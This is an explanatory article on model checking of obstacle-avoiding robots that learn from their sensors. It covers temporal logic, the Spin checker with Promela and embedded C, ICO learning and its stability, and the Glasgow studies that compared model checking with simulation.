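# Model checking obstacle-avoiding robots that learn from their sensors: what it can and cannot prove

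## What is model checking, and what does it check in a robot?

Model checking is an automatic way to find out whether a finite model of a system has a stated property. A program searches every state the model can reach for a violation and, if it finds one, returns the steps that lead there. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, proposed the method independently in the early 1980s, and engineers first used it on computer hardware and communication protocols. Robots are harder to check because they move through continuous space among objects that nobody has listed in advance, and some also change their behaviour as they drive.

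### The closed loop

An obstacle-avoiding robot runs in a closed loop, in which its sensor readings change how it moves and its movement changes the next readings. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*. The robot drives straight until an obstacle comes into view. The sensor signal then starts a turn, which shifts the obstacle across the robot's view. Once the obstacle is out of view, the robot stops turning and drives straight again. It needs only the obstacle's position relative to itself, not a map.

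One pass around this loop is easy to follow, but a long series of passes may not be. In an example from Chandler and colleagues, a robot in a corner faces a wall, and a turn to either side would take the wall out of view. A left turn leads to open floor. A right turn brings the robot up against a second wall, where it has to choose again, and if it then turns left, it faces an obstacle again. A controller with no memory and no preference between left and right can keep alternating between these turns and never leave the corner. The fault is in the sequence of turns rather than in any single turn, so a method has to examine sequences to find it.

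Learning adds a slower change on top of the loop. Kirwan's University of Glasgow thesis, *Applying model checking to agent-based learning systems* (2014), studied a robot that adjusts a number, called a weight, as it drives. The weight sets how strongly the robot turns in response to a distant signal, which gives early warning of an obstacle. Because the weight changes, the same obstacle at the same distance can produce a different turn an hour later. A later contact signal, from touch or near-touch, triggers a fixed reflex.

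### States, transitions and runs

A state describes everything that affects what can happen next. For a learning robot, that means its position and heading, the positions of the obstacles, and the current value of the learned weight. A transition is one step from a state to a possible next state. A run is a sequence of states that begins in a permitted start state and follows transitions, possibly forever. Many papers call a run a "path" or "execution". A state is reachable if some run arrives at it.

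The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual formal model as a tuple (S, A, →, I, AP, L). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and → is the set of permitted steps (s, a, s′). I is the set of start states. AP is a set of yes-or-no facts, such as "the robot is touching something", and L labels each state with the facts that are true in it.

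The model is finite if S is finite. A real robot's position varies continuously, so the model must round it. Pagojus, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation and Model Checking for Close to Real-time Overtaking Planning*, divide a road into squares, each as long as the distance their car covers in one time-step at default speed. The learned weight must also be rounded to a fixed step and given a largest value. Once it has finitely many values, the weight is one more variable in the state, and learning is a transition that changes it. Model checking can then include learning, although Kirwan remarks that learning is generally thought to lie outside its scope.

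A state may have several successors, which is called nondeterminism. Model builders use it to represent what they do not know. In a toy model, much cruder than anything in the literature, a robot is in one of three situations: *clear* (nothing in range), *near* (the distant signal is on) or *contact* (the contact signal is on). Its weight is 0 or 1. It starts in *clear* with weight 0.

| State | Possible next states |
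|---|---|
| clear, 0 | clear, 0 or near, 0 |
| near, 0 | contact, 0 |
| contact, 0 | clear, 1 |
| clear, 1 | clear, 1 or near, 1 |
| near, 1 | clear, 1 |

With weight 0, the robot does not turn early enough and touches the obstacle. The touch raises the weight to 1, and from then on the robot turns away in time. The model leaves open whether an obstacle comes into range, so the two rows for *clear* each have two entries.

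### Properties in temporal logic

To check a property automatically, we have to write it in a language with an exact meaning. The standard language for describing runs is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced into the study of programs in 1977. LTL joins the yes-or-no facts with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and adds operators for time. G means "always" (now and at every later moment), F means "eventually" (now or at some later moment), X means "at the next moment", and U means "until".

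G(no collision) is true of a run if the robot never collides with anything during it. This is a safety property, a claim that something bad never happens. If it is false, the finite part of the run up to the first collision is enough to prove it false.

F G(weight constant) is true of a run if, after some moment, the weight never changes again. This is a liveness property, a claim that something good eventually happens, in this case that learning settles. No finite stretch of driving can refute it, because the weight might still settle later. Reversing the letters gives a weaker property, G F(weight constant), which only requires that steps without a change keep occurring. A weight that changes every ten seconds forever would satisfy it. Because "constant" compares two moments and the labels describe only one, the model has to carry a flag that is true when the last step left the weight unchanged.

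An LTL formula holds for a model when it holds on every run of the model, so LTL cannot express some reasonable-sounding claims about what could happen. The Turing Award lecture *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) gives the example of a system that can always be restarted, meaning that from any reachable state, some continuation leads back to the start. Similarly, LTL can express that a robot in a corner will get out, but not that it could. Branching-time logics such as CTL (computation tree logic) can express both possibilities.

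Choosing the right properties to check is also difficult. A robot with a flat battery satisfies G(no collision), which means "never collide", because it can't move. Engineers therefore usually add a liveness property such as G F(robot moves), which requires that the robot always eventually moves again. Even then, it is hard to know when the list of properties is complete. Sifakis, in his part of the lecture, sees no consensus on what completeness would mean for a set of requirements.

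### The search, step by step

The most direct kind of model checker is an explicit-state one. Holzmann's *Explicit-State Model Checking* defines this as a checker that stores each state's description explicitly, whereas a symbolic checker uses a formula that covers many states at once.

1. Put the start states on a to-do list and in a visited set.
2. Take a state off the list. If it violates the property, stop and report it.
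3. Otherwise work out all its successors. Ignore those already in the visited set. Add the others to the set and to the list, and note for each which state it came from.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

To check G(no contact) on the toy model, the search begins at (clear, 0), whose successors are itself, which has already been visited, and (near, 0). The only step from (near, 0) is to (contact, 0), which violates the property. Following the notes backwards gives the counterexample trace (clear, 0), (near, 0), (contact, 0). This result is expected, since an untrained robot bumps into things.

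A more sensible property is G(weight 1 implies no contact). This time the search continues past (contact, 0), which satisfies the property, reaches (clear, 1) and (near, 1), and stops when it finds no new states. None of the five states it has visited violates the property. A sixth state, (contact, 1), would violate it, but no run reaches that state. The toy has infinitely many runs, some of them endless, and the result holds for all of them because every run stays within these five states.

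The counterexample trace may be the most useful thing a model checker produces. Clarke writes in the lecture that some people use model checking only to get these traces. A trace can also serve as a plan. Pagojus and colleagues had the checker test the claim that their car never completes an overtaking manoeuvre, and the counterexample was a list of actions for overtaking. Chandler and colleagues do something similar for obstacle avoidance, with a small checker that runs on the robot.

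### Liveness and cycles

A liveness violation is an endless run, but a model checker can describe it finitely because the model is finite. If the weight changes forever on some run, at least one of the finitely many weight-changing transitions must occur infinitely often, and the part of the run between two of its occurrences forms a cycle. Conversely, if a run reaches a cycle containing a weight change, it can repeat that cycle forever. So F G(weight constant) fails exactly when the model has a reachable cycle containing a weight change, and the counterexample is a finite path to the cycle plus one pass around it.

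In the toy model, the weight changes only in the step from (contact, 0) to (clear, 1), and nothing leads back from weight 1 to weight 0, so the property holds. If we let the robot forget by adding a step from (clear, 1) to (clear, 0), the property fails. The new step creates a cycle from *clear* to *near* to *contact* and back to *clear*, and the weight rises and falls once in each cycle.

F(weight 1), the claim that the robot eventually learns, fails even without forgetting, because the model can repeat the step from (clear, 0) to itself forever. This is a run on which no obstacle ever comes into range. To disprove a property of this form, the search has to find a path into a cycle such that the promised event never happens on the path or the cycle.

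In general, a checker translates the negation of the LTL formula into a small automaton, runs it alongside the model, and looks for cycles in the combination. Clarke and colleagues report that the running time is proportional to the size of the model and exponential in the length of the formula. The exponential growth is usually tolerable because formulas are short.

### Spin and Promela

The checker in Kirwan's thesis is Spin, an explicit-state tool that Gerard Holzmann and others developed at Bell Labs. Holzmann (1997), in *The Model Checker SPIN*, reports its use on everything from outlines of distributed algorithms to the detailed code that controls telephone exchanges. Its input language, Promela, looks rather like C, but RTEMS's *Modelling with Promela*, a guide from an operating-system project, stresses that it is a modelling language and not a programming language. The main difference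 is nondeterministic choice. Here is the toy robot in Promela:

```
mtype = { clear, near, contact };
mtype d = clear;
bit w = 0;

active proctype robot() {
  do
  :: d == clear ->
       if
       :: d = near     /* an obstacle comes into range */
       :: d = clear    /* none does */
       fi
  :: d == near && w == 0 -> d = contact
  :: d == near && w == 1 -> d = clear
  :: d == contact -> atomic { w = 1; d = clear }
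  od
}
```

Each double colon starts an option, which is available only while its guard, the condition before the arrow, is true. The `do` loop repeats forever. In the inner `if`, both options are always available and the choice between them is left open, so Spin follows both in a verification run. This is the standard way to model an unknown environment. The Spin manual recommends it for communication protocols, where the modeller can let a channel lose or duplicate messages. The options carry no probabilities, so rare and common events are treated alike.

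Promela's own variables hold only whole numbers, which would make a robot's turning angles less accurate. Kirwan avoided this by embedding C code in the Promela model.

### How this differs from simulation

Spin can also simulate a single run, picking an option at random wherever there is a choice. Spin's guide to verification recommends doing this first, to catch the simpler mistakes. A simulator outside Spin can also include friction, gravity and other physics at a level of detail that no exhaustive search could handle. But simulation cannot rule anything out. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) concludes that testing and simulation alone are not enough to establish that an autonomous robot is correct. Even falsification, which deliberately searches for failures, gives no guarantee when it finds none, as Manganaris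 and colleagues point out.

The toy model shows how simulation can mislead. Suppose a simulator chooses between the two options at (clear, 0) by tossing a fair coin. The chance that no obstacle has appeared after 20 tosses is 1 in 1,048,576. A thousand simulated runs of reasonable length would almost certainly all end with weight 1, which could lead someone to conclude wrongly that the robot always learns. The exhaustive search immediately finds the exception, a run in which no obstacle ever appears.

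A person has to decide whether the exception matters. It can occur in practice, because a robot may run in an empty room. But if they know the room has furniture, they can add the assumption that obstacles keep coming into range (a fairness condition), and F(weight 1) holds under that assumption.

In *Model checking for improved adaptive behaviour*, Miller, Kirwan and colleagues (2013) applied model checking to a robot that learns to avoid obstacles. They found that an assumption drawn from vigorous simulation was wrong.

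All this assumes that the search has finished. By default, Spin follows each path for at most 10,000 steps, and a search that hits this limit is incomplete. When memory runs short, Spin can use a mode that stores only a few bits per state but may miss some states. A result of "no errors found" from such a run is good evidence but not a proof.

### What the verdict is about

Model checking can easily run out of memory because of state explosion, in which the number of states multiplies as variables, obstacles or possible maps are added to the model. An n-bit counter alone has 2ⁿ states. Abstraction replaces a detailed model with a simpler one that leaves out whatever the property should not depend on.

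The computer searches a model of the robot, so even a certain result is about the model. Sifakis calls a model faithful if there is a checkable relation between it and the system which guarantees that whatever holds for the model also holds for the system. He writes that such models are fairly easy to generate for computer hardware. In 2009, nobody knew how to build them at the same level of detail for hardware and software together, and a model of a robot must also include its wheels and the floor it drives on.

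In practice, researchers state assumptions instead. Chandler and colleagues assume that the surroundings stand still, that the robot's movements stay within a set tolerance, and that the noise in its laser scanner has a known bound. Pagojus and colleagues assume that every other vehicle advances exactly one square per time-step, so no other vehicle in their model brakes.

Their tests show that a plan that is safe in the model can still lead to a crash outside it. Spin only returned plans in which the car overtakes without a crash. In a simulator with realistic physics, a car following those plans covered at least 40 km on average and passed 214 vehicles before it hit something. The usual cause was inaccurate sensing. Spin searched the model exhaustively, but the model had the other cars in the wrong places.

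## How does a robot learn to avoid obstacles from its own sensors?

The robot in Kirwan's thesis learns by a rule called input correlation (ICO) learning. Porr and Wörgötter introduced the rule in 2006, in *Strongly improved stability and faster convergence of temporal sequence learning*, for situations in which one sensation regularly comes before another. For example, a young child reaching for a hot surface feels its heat before touching it. At first the child has only a reflex and pulls back after being burned. Once the child remembers a burn, they pull back when they feel the heat.

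For an obstacle-avoiding robot, the distant signal corresponds to the heat and the contact signal to the burn. The robot starts with a working reflex and a learned weight of zero, so at first it reacts only to touch. As it learns, it starts reacting to the distant signal, before it touches the obstacle. It needs no teacher or map to learn, only a contact signal whose nonzero values count as errors.

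### The learning rule

The weight changes according to this equation:

dw/dt = μ · u_distant · d(u_contact)/dt

Here w is the learned weight and dw/dt is its rate of change. The learning rate μ is a small positive number that the designer picks. The filtered distant and contact signals are u_distant and u_contact. The last factor, d(u_contact)/dt, is positive while the filtered contact signal rises and negative while it falls.

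Without the filters, the warning might be over before the robot touches anything. Each filter turns a brief pulse into a response that swells and then dies away, so a trace of the warning is still there when the contact arrives. Some made-up readings show the effect:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_distant | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| u_contact | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| change in u_contact | 0 | 0 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
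| product | 0 | 0 | +4 | −1 | 0 |

The products add up to +3, so with μ = 0.1 the weight rises by 0.3. The contact signal falls by as much as it rose, but the distant signal is weaker by then, so the fall subtracts less than the rise added. If the touch instead comes at step 1 and the distant signal begins at step 2, the products are 0, −4, −3, 0 and 0, and the weight drops by 0.7. The rule therefore strengthens the response to signals that come before a touch and weakens the response to signals that come after one.

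The robot steers by a weighted sum of the same two signals:

v = w_reflex · u_contact + w · u_distant

The output v is the steering angle, and w_reflex is the fixed strength of the reflex. To distinguish left from right, the designer can define each signal as the difference between a left and a right sensor, so that it is positive for an obstacle on the left and negative for one on the right. Both factors in the learning rule change sign together, so a touch on either side raises the weight.

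The delay between warning and touch varies with the robot's speed and angle of approach. Porr and Wörgötter therefore pass the distant signal through several filters, some quick and some slow. Each filter's output has its own weight and adds one term to the steering sum, and every weight follows the same rule.

What the robot learns depends on its reflex. Porr and Wörgötter show that the learned response has the same sign as the reflex and comes when the reflex would otherwise have started. Their 2006 robots had a reflex that turned them towards white disks on the floor, and they learned to head for the disks from a distance. With a reflex that backs away from obstacles, the same equation produces avoidance. A bad reflex is a serious problem because the rule has no other source of information about which way to turn. *A differential Hebbian framework for biologically-plausible motor control*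 (2020), which proposes a different family of learning rules, notes that ICO learning fails unless the feedback controller already connects the right inputs to the right outputs.

### Why learning stops when the touching stops

If the robot no longer touches anything, u_contact and its rate of change stay at zero. The product is then zero however strong the distant signal is, so the weight stops changing. *Bootstrapping Concept Formation in Small Neural Networks* (2021) calls the rule "intrinsically convergent" because learning ends once the learned response is strong enough to replace the reflex.

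A robot learning to avoid obstacles may well settle on a weight that is good enough but not optimal. The weight rises when the robot turns too little and touches the obstacle, but turning too much usually has no effect because the robot still misses the obstacle. A contact signal that could lower the weight arrives only if the excessive turn takes the robot into something on the other side.

Learning does not stop as reliably under isotropic sequence order (ISO) learning, the older rule from which Porr and Wörgötter derived ICO. The last factor in ISO is the rate of change of the output v, not of the contact signal. Because v includes w · u_distant, the distant signal is partly correlated with itself, and a larger weight produces a larger output, which can increase the weight further. Porr and Wörgötter proved that this self-correlation vanishes, but only in the limit of extremely slow learning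 and for a suitable set of filters.

In their simulation of a disk-seeking robot, the ICO weights were stable after two learning experiences at a learning rate of 5 · 10⁻⁵. With ISO at the same rate, the robot first learned to drive to the disk, but its weights kept drifting until they changed sign and it began avoiding the disk. It never touched the disk again, so nothing could correct the mistake.

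### What the stability proof covers

In the 2006 paper, stability means that the weights converge to finite values after a disturbance, such as the appearance of an obstacle. Porr and Wörgötter prove this under several conditions:

- The reflex loop is itself stable, so the contact signal always decays to zero after a disturbance.
- The robot and its surroundings together behave approximately linearly: doubling the disturbance roughly doubles the response.
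- Somewhere in the loop there is a low-pass element, which smooths out rapid changes. The filters or the environment can supply it.
- The effective learning rate is below 1.

The effective learning rate, μ · |F| · |U|², must stay below 1 at every frequency. F is the response of the reflex loop to a disturbance, and U is the response of the distant pathway to the same disturbance. The final weight is a fraction with denominator 1 − μ · F · |U|², and the condition keeps this denominator away from zero. In practice, this means the robot must not overshoot on its first learning experience. Just below the limit, the robot can learn from a single touch, which Porr and Wörgötter call one-shot learning.

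They tested the limit in a few hundred simulations, counting a run as a success once the robot had met the disk nearly head-on four times in a row. With ICO, almost no runs failed up to μ = 0.0002. Failures appeared above that value, where the learned response had become stronger than the reflex it was replacing.

F and U depend on the surroundings as well as the robot, so a learning rate that is safe in one arena can be too high in another where the signals are stronger. The linearity condition also excludes on/off bumper switches. Even with a proof that the weight stays finite, we don't know how many times the robot will touch something before it learns, or whether its reflex will always act in time.

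On a real robot, the weights settled only approximately. Porr and Wörgötter gave the disk-seeking task to a robot with a camera, using the bottom line of the image for the reflex and the top line as the distant signal. After about ten contacts the robot began turning towards disks from some 50 cm away, and after about fifteen it reached roughly 90% of the disks its camera could see. But because of inertia, imperfect motors and camera noise, the contact signal was never quite zero, so the weights kept changing throughout the experiment. They oscillated around their best values, for hours in some runs, without diverging.

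So the liveness property F G(weight constant), which the equation seems to guarantee once contacts cease, did not hold for this robot as built. A simple remedy is to treat small errors as zero. In another experiment, with a mechanical arm, Porr and Wörgötter did this for any position within 1° of the target, and the weights stabilised after four trials.

### Robots that learned from touch

The closest experiment on obstacle avoidance itself is an earlier one that used ISO learning. In *Isotropic Sequence Order Learning*, Porr and Wörgötter (2003) fitted a commercial robot, 16 cm across, with three collision switches and two infrared range finders that reacted at up to 15 cm. The robot drove at about 0.45 metres per second in a 240 by 200 cm arena with three obstacles. At that speed, a range of 15 cm gives about a third of a second of warning on a head-on approach. The robot's filters covered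 delays from 50 to 500 milliseconds.

At first the robot hit obstacles often and sometimes got trapped against them. In the trial that the paper documents in detail, the last collision came after 85 seconds, and the robot then steered around everything in smooth curves. Its weights stabilised only approximately. When the robot passes a wall at a slant, it gets a signal from one range finder and then from the other, and under ISO learning these two signals keep changing each other's weights even after the collision switches have stopped firing. ICO removes this effect because only the contact signal can trigger a weight change.

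In some runs, the robot learned to stop in front of an obstacle, or to rock slightly back and forth there, instead of driving smoothly. The contact signal stays at zero in these cases, so, as Porr and Wörgötter point out, the behaviour is entirely compatible with the goal of avoiding obstacles. This is the same useless solution as in the flat-battery problem, but here the robot learned it. The learning rule contains nothing that corresponds to G F(robot moves), so a designer who wants that property has to check it separately.

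A second robot shows how much the arena matters. *Spatial Properties of STDP in a Self-Learning Spiking Neural Network* (Lobov, Mikhaylov and colleagues, 2020) describes a LEGO robot with two touch sensors and two ultrasonic sonars that switched on when an obstacle was within 15 cm. The robot learned by spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a rule for simulated nerve cells that fire in pulses. Like ICO, STDP depends on which signal comes first, though the two rules differ in their details.

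This robot learned to avoid obstacles in about two minutes in an arena of one square metre, but took 10 to 20 minutes in a room of 50 square metres with a few obstacles. Lobov and colleagues explain that the speed of learning depends on how long the touch sensors are active in total, and a robot in a large, nearly empty room rarely touches anything. When the researchers held the robot still and brought objects up to it by hand, five presentations on each side were enough. The number of touches is therefore a better measure of how much such a robot has learned than the minutes it has spent driving.

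The LEGO robot never reached 100% avoidance in the arena. When it met an obstacle head-on, both sonars responded at once and the associations for left and right competed. The sonars' narrow field of view also caused problems. Porr and Wörgötter describe how the surroundings had a similar effect on their camera robot. If it met a disk and immediately bumped into a wall, the retraction from the wall altered the contact signal, and the robot learned from a coincidence that had nothing to do with the disk. They note that this effect can be drastic in a corner.

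### An example robot

The real robots are too complex to follow by hand, so the example here is a small invented robot that uses only whole numbers.

It meets obstacles one at a time. An obstacle first comes into range at some distance D, which is at most 3, and the distance falls by 1 at each step. The robot behaves as follows:

- At distances 3 and 2 it receives the distant signal and turns by w units, where w is its learned weight.
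- If its turns for this obstacle add up to 4 units or more, it has cleared the obstacle.
- If it has not cleared the obstacle by distance 1, it touches it. The contact signal triggers the reflex, which clears the obstacle, and w rises by 1.
- Distance 0 is a collision.

A touch happens before the robot collides with anything, as if a feeler stuck out in front of its body and reached the obstacle first. As long as the reflex works, the robot never gets to distance 0, which would be a collision.

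Suppose that every obstacle comes into range at D = 3 and that the robot starts with w = 0.

| Obstacle | w on approach | Turn at distance 3 | Turn at distance 2 | Total turn | Touch? | w afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | 2 |
| third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | no | 2 |

After two touches the weight w is 2, which is just enough for the robot to avoid the third obstacle. The same happens with every later obstacle, so the robot never touches anything again and w stays at 2. These numbers depend on D, because an obstacle that comes into range later leaves the robot less room to turn.

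The example keeps the main feature of ICO learning, which is that touches change the weight and it otherwise stays constant. But the example leaves out the timing. Each touch adds exactly 1 to the weight, whereas under the real rule the size of the change depends on how the two signals overlap, and the weight can also decrease.

### Why the weight belongs in the state

At distance 3, the example robot always gets the same reading from its sensors, but it turns by 0, then 1, then 2 units on its first three approaches. Because each touch changes how the robot responds, a list of its responses to each reading would be out of date after the next touch.

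Its state therefore has to contain at least the distance, the turn so far and w. The first approach starts in state (3, 0, 0) and continues to (2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), where the robot touches the obstacle. The third starts in (3, 0, 2) and ends in (2, 2, 2), where the robot has cleared the obstacle. If a modeller left w out, both approaches would start in the same state. The model would then have to allow a turn of 0, 1 or 2 units at every encounter, so it would include a run that is impossible for the robot, in which it turns by 0 each time and touches obstacles forever.

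An exact model of a real robot that learns by ICO must also include the contents of its filters, because the change in the weight depends on how much of the warning signal is left in them. Porr and Wörgötter's 2003 robot used 20 filtered range-finder signals to control both its speed and its steering, so it had 40 learned weights. In *Model checking learning agent systems using Promela with embedded C code*, Kirwan, Miller and Porr (2016) set out to verify this kind of system.

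A robot can also store what it has learned outside its weights. The robot in *Bio-Inspired Autonomous Learning Algorithm With Application to Mobile Robot Obstacle Avoidance* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2022) learns from ultrasonic distance readings without having to touch anything. Its weights rise as it nears an obstacle and decay to their starting value once it has passed, because otherwise it would keep turning. The learning rate stays changed, which makes the weights rise faster the next time. Someone who looked only at the weights between two obstacles would conclude that the robot had learned nothing, so a model of it needs to include the learning rate in its state as well.

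## What did model checking find in a robot that learns this way?

In June 2013, Miller and colleagues reported at a control-engineering conference in Birmingham that model checking had refuted an assumption that simulation had supported. Their robot avoids obstacles using sequence learning, a family of rules that includes ICO.

A refutation like this requires less trust in the model than a proof does, because anyone who doubts the counterexample can start the simulator in the same state and see whether the same thing happens. If it does, the assumption is false in the simulator too. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the model, the simulator, or both. A result of "no errors" can't be checked this way because there is no single run to replay.

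Simulation can support a false assumption. As an invented illustration, suppose that nearly every obstacle in the example robot's simulated arena comes into range at distance 3. The robot touches two obstacles, its weight reaches 2, and it avoids the rest. After enough runs, we might reasonably assume that the robot never needs more than two touches. That assumption fails if something hides the third obstacle until it is at distance 2. The robot then has time for only one turn of 2 units but needs to turn 4, so it touches the obstacle.

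Simulation can easily miss late obstacles if they are rare, just as it can miss the empty room in the toy model. If a model checker can set each obstacle's distance to 3 or 2, it has only 18 combinations of distance, turn and weight to check, and one of them is a touch at weight 2. It finds this touch only because the modeller allowed for late obstacles. If the model had fixed the distance at 3, the exhaustive search would have confirmed the false assumption.

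### The Glasgow models

The work was under way by April 2012, when the programme of the Manchester workshop ARW (2012) listed a short talk by Kirwan and Alice Miller, "Progress on Model Checking Robot Behaviour". The same four people wrote the Birmingham paper and a 44-page journal article, *Formal Modeling of Robot Behavior with Learning* (Kirwan, Miller and colleagues, 2013). One of them, Porr, had devised ICO learning with Wörgötter and knew the robots and their simulations first-hand.

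Kirwan's thesis, supervised by Miller, followed in 2014. Its models include a highly detailed Promela model of the robot and an abstract one. Kirwan compares the models with simulation and argues that the results make a strong case for using model checking alongside simulation.

The 2016 article by Kirwan and colleagues is partly a guide for other engineers. It says that in most cases novices cannot apply model checking, and that the standard tools are rarely enough without further techniques. It therefore demonstrates two such techniques in detail on what it calls a fairly simple system, a robot that moves about a fixed circular environment. The robot's learning rule is inspired by insects, which learn to avoid obstacles from pain signals in their antennae. The first technique embeds C code in the Promela model so that the robot's movement is accurate. The second is an abstraction, proved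 sound, that covers several environments at once.

In a detailed model of one fixed arena, each starting state leads to exactly one run if the robot's program and the arena are deterministic. The search can then vary only the starting position, heading and weight, unless the modeller adds other choices, such as sensor errors. It can prove a property for every start in that arena, but the proof does not cover the same arena with an extra obstacle.

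Miller and Porr later worked on Chandler and colleagues' on-board planner, which uses a model checker to plan from current sensor readings. People can follow how the checker arrived at a plan. Chandler and colleagues argue that deep reinforcement learning makes rigid decisions from generalisations that ignore the local surroundings.

### Why the movement needs C

Some robot models need no geometry. *Using Model Checking to Formally Verify Rendezvous Algorithms for Robots with Lights* (2019) uses Spin to check whether two robots with coloured lights meet. While a robot is moving, the model treats its position as undetermined.

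With antennae, small differences in position decide whether the robot touches something. For a robot with two antennae in a round arena, a model has to do roughly the following at each step:

1. Move the robot. From position (x, y) with heading θ, a step of length s leads to (x + s·cos θ, y + s·sin θ).
2. Work out where the antenna tips are. If an antenna has length L and sticks out at an angle α from the heading, its tip is at (x + L·cos(θ + α), y + L·sin(θ + α)). The other antenna has −α in place of α.
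3. Test for contact. With the centre of the arena at (0, 0), a tip has reached the wall if its distance from the centre is at least the radius of the arena. It has reached a round obstacle if its distance from the obstacle's centre is at most the obstacle's radius.
4. Turn the contacts into signals, apply the learning rule to the weight, and change the heading.

Promela has only whole numbers, so it represents movement at an angle poorly. A robot that moves one unit per step at 20° to the x-axis should add 0.94 to x and 0.34 to y each time, but rounding makes these 1 and 0. After ten steps the robot should be at (9.4, 3.4), but the model puts it at (10, 0). If there is an obstacle of radius 1 at (9.4, 3.4), the real robot hits it while the modelled robot passes well clear. Even an exhaustive search would miss this collision, because the modelled robot moves in the wrong direction.

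A modeller could count in hundredths of a unit instead, which in this case reduces the error to about 0.02 units after ten steps. But Promela has no sine or cosine, so the modeller would also have to supply a table of their values for every heading. C has decimals and trigonometric functions.

### How Spin runs C code

According to RTEMS, Spin converts a Promela model into a C program. That program carries out the search, so a modeller can compile other C functions into it.

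Holzmann and Joshi describe how to embed C code in a model in *Model-Driven Software Verification*. They wanted to check application code almost unchanged, using only a small test harness in Promela to drive it. They worried that someone writing a model by hand may misunderstand the program. If the checker then finds an error, investigating it often exposes the misunderstanding, but if it finds none, the user may wrongly conclude that the program is correct. Embedding lets the model of a learning robot use the same learning function as the robot's own software, if that software is in C.

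They use four commands:

- `c_decl` introduces the names and types of C variables and functions.
- `c_track` gives Spin the memory address and size of a C variable that belongs to the state.
- `c_code` runs a piece of C as one transition.
- `c_expr` evaluates a C condition, which must not change anything, to decide whether a transition is available.

Here is the example robot, with its movement and learning in C and every obstacle coming into range at distance 3:

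```
/* robot.c */
int w = 0, turn = 0;

int approach(int d) {
  if (d == 1) { w = w + 1; turn = 0; return 3; }  /* touch */
  turn = turn + w;
  if (turn >= 4) { turn = 0; return 3; }          /* cleared */
  return d - 1;
}
```

```
/* robot.pml */
c_decl {
  extern int w, turn;
  extern int approach(int);
};
c_track "&w"    "sizeof(int)";
c_track "&turn" "sizeof(int)";

byte d = 3;

active proctype robot() {
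  do
  :: c_code { now.d = approach(now.d); }
  od
}
```

The function `approach` takes the current distance and returns the next distance. It returns 3 when the robot has dealt with one obstacle and another comes into range. In the C code, `now.d` refers to the Promela variable `d`.

After each call, Spin copies the values of `w` and `turn` into its record of the state, next to `d`. It then looks the record up in the visited set, as it would for an ordinary Promela model. Written as (distance, turn so far, weight), the search visits:

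(3, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (3, 0, 1), (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1), (3, 0, 2), (2, 2, 2)

The next state would be (3, 0, 2) again, so the search ends after eight states. To let obstacles also come into range at distance 2, the modeller has to write that choice in Promela, because Spin cannot detect choices made inside a C function. If `approach` picked the distance with a random-number generator, the search would explore only the value generated and not the other.

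The two versions of the example give different verdicts on some properties:

| Property | Every obstacle at distance 3 | Each at 3 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never collides | holds | holds |
| The weight never exceeds 2 | holds | fails |
| Once the weight is 2, there are no more touches | holds | fails |
| The weight eventually stays constant | holds | holds |

With late obstacles the weight can rise to 4, at which point a single turn is enough and the touching stops.

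Moving a calculation into C does not by itself change the number of states. Holzmann and Joshi modelled noughts and crosses in pure Promela and again with the board in C. Both versions had 5,510 states and 942 winning positions.

Searches for real robot problems are much larger than the example, but they can still be quick. In the study of robots with lights, one Spin run had covered a million states and 3.86 million transitions after 2.25 seconds, using about 146 megabytes of memory. It had followed one path for 19,582 steps because the command had raised Spin's default limit of 10,000. The run found an endless cycle that violated the gathering requirement, and Spin saved the counterexample in a file for replay.

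### What happens if a variable is left out

Spin uses a tracked variable for two purposes, which Holzmann and Joshi call state tracking and state matching. State tracking restores the variable's old value when the search backs up to try another option. State matching compares its value with those in the visited set to decide whether a state is new.

Without tracking, values carry over from one branch of the search to another. Suppose the model starts with a choice between an arena with obstacles and an empty one. The search tries the arena with obstacles first, and the weight `w` rises to 2. It then returns to the start to try the empty arena. Spin restores its own variables, but if the modeller forgot the `c_track` line for `w`, the weight is still 2. The robot then enters the empty arena with a weight learned from touches that happened only in the other branch.

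Adding "UnMatched" to a `c_track` line makes Spin restore the variable but ignore it when comparing states. This is useful for data that the program needs but the property doesn't depend on. Using it for the learned weight would be a serious mistake. The example search would go through (3, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and the touch would then lead to (3, 0, 1). With the weight ignored, this state matches the first, so the search would stop there. Spin would report that the weight never reaches 2, although it does after the robot's second touch. Spin would also miss any fault that appears only after learning, because it would have examined only the untrained robot.

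Holzmann and Joshi give an example with two counters, x and y, which both start at 0 and go up by 1 at each step. Counter x returns to 0 when it reaches 3, and y when it reaches 4. Spin checks whether x + y is always even, but it treats two states as the same if their sums are both even or both odd. The first step leads from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both sums are even, so Spin treats (1, 1) as a state it has already seen, stops, and reports that the property holds. Two steps later the counters would have reached (0, 3), whose sum is odd.

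Ignoring a variable is safe if the states that Spin then treats as the same also behave the same. Holzmann and Joshi state this as two conditions. Here, s ∼ t means that Spin treats the states s and t as the same.

- If s ∼ t and there is a step t → t′, then there is also a step s → s′ with s′ ∼ t′.
- If s ∼ t, every basic fact used in the property has the same truth value in s and t.

A relation that meets the first condition is a bisimulation. Matching counter states by whether their sum is even or odd fails this condition, because (1, 1) and (2, 2) both have even sums, but the next sum is even after (1, 1) and odd after (2, 2). Matching robot states that differ only in the hidden weight also fails, because the robot goes from (3, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0) but from (3, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), where the number of turns so far is different.

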